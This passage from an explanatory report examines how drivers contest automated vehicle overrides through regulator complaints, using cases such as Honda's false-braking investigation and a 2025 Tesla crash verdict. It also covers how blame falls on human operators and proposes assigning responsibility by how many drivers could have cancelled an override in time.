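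A few hundred complaints can start this process, but finishing it can take years. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into false emergency braking in about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints, or one for every 6,100 cars. More than two years later, the agency moved the case to the second stage and extended it to nearly 3 million cars. Honda had suggested that some owners might not properly understand the system's limits. Tesla acted much faster when a software update made some of its cars brake falsely in October 2021. It withdrew the update almost at once and recalled nearly 12,000 cars within days, probably because it could see a sudden change after one update and could reverse it remotely.

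Ghanipoor Machiani, Baradaran and Jahangiri (2025), in *A Holistic Inquiry of Intelligent Speed-Assist Technology*, show how hard it is to find patterns in the agency's data. They began with 2,071,055 complaint records going back to 1949 and 293,690 recall records. Limiting these to passenger vehicles and searching for terms such as "speed control", "cruise control" and "throttle" left 100,477 complaints and 6,003 recalls. Common themes were malfunctions, sensor or map errors, unintended acceleration and difficulty refusing the system.

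Complaints about speed control have been treated as relevant to intelligent speed assistance (ISA), but very few can be about ISA itself. They peaked around 2004, when American cars didn't have ISA, and the keywords used to identify them also match complaints about stuck accelerators and broken cruise control. Ford had the most complaints, with 29,133, but many of these may be explained by a cruise-control switch that could catch fire, for which it recalled about 14 million vehicles between 1999 and 2009. The totals also aren't adjusted for sales.

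Dividing the number of recalls by the number of complaints would also not give a success rate, because a recall that covers several models can fill several rows of the database, and one recall can deal with thousands of complaints. To find out how often complaining works, somebody would have to follow individual complaints to their outcome. A simple form for recording whether the car braked, steered or limited its speed against the driver's command would make this much easier than searching for keywords.

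Complaining to the regulator is a slow and uncertain way for an individual to contest an override. But when it works, every owner gets a free repair, including the many who noticed something odd and never reported it.

### Who gets the blame

Blame often falls on the person nominally in control, as Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish compares it to the human operator of a complex system, who absorbs the blame when the system fails, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors, although automation had left them with little practice at what they suddenly had to do.

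Experiments support this only in part. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a second driver who could intervene, and each could be a human or a machine. When only one driver had made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether it was human or machine. When a human and a machine had both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less.

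In experiments, participants put most of the blame on the driver when the driver failed to see a pedestrian and the car then failed to brake. People would probably blame the car if it overrode a driver who was driving correctly and swerved into someone, because only the car was wrong. But the participants knew exactly what had happened, whereas after a real crash, a driver who insists that the car swerved by itself may have no way to prove it.

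One objection to making overrides refusable is that it gives manufacturers an excuse. Their lawyers can argue that a driver who didn't cancel the braking chose to let it continue, and that a driver who did cancel it caused the crash. The excuse doesn't always succeed. In August 2025 a Miami jury assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility for a fatal crash in which a driver had looked for a dropped phone while using the car's driver assistance. Tesla had argued that the driver was solely at fault because his foot was on the accelerator, which it said had overruled the system. The evidence included data that the plaintiffs' expert had recovered from the car after Tesla said it couldn't find the data.

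Removing drivers' ability to refuse an override would be a bad way to protect them from blame, because they would also lose a chance to prevent the crash. It would be fairer to assign responsibility by how many attentive drivers could have cancelled the override in the time available. If 95 in 100 could have, as when a speed limiter gradually slows a car on an empty road, the driver bears much of the responsibility for letting it continue. If only five could have, because the car braked 0.8 seconds before a falsely detected collision, the right to refuse should add almost nothing to the manufacturer's defence.
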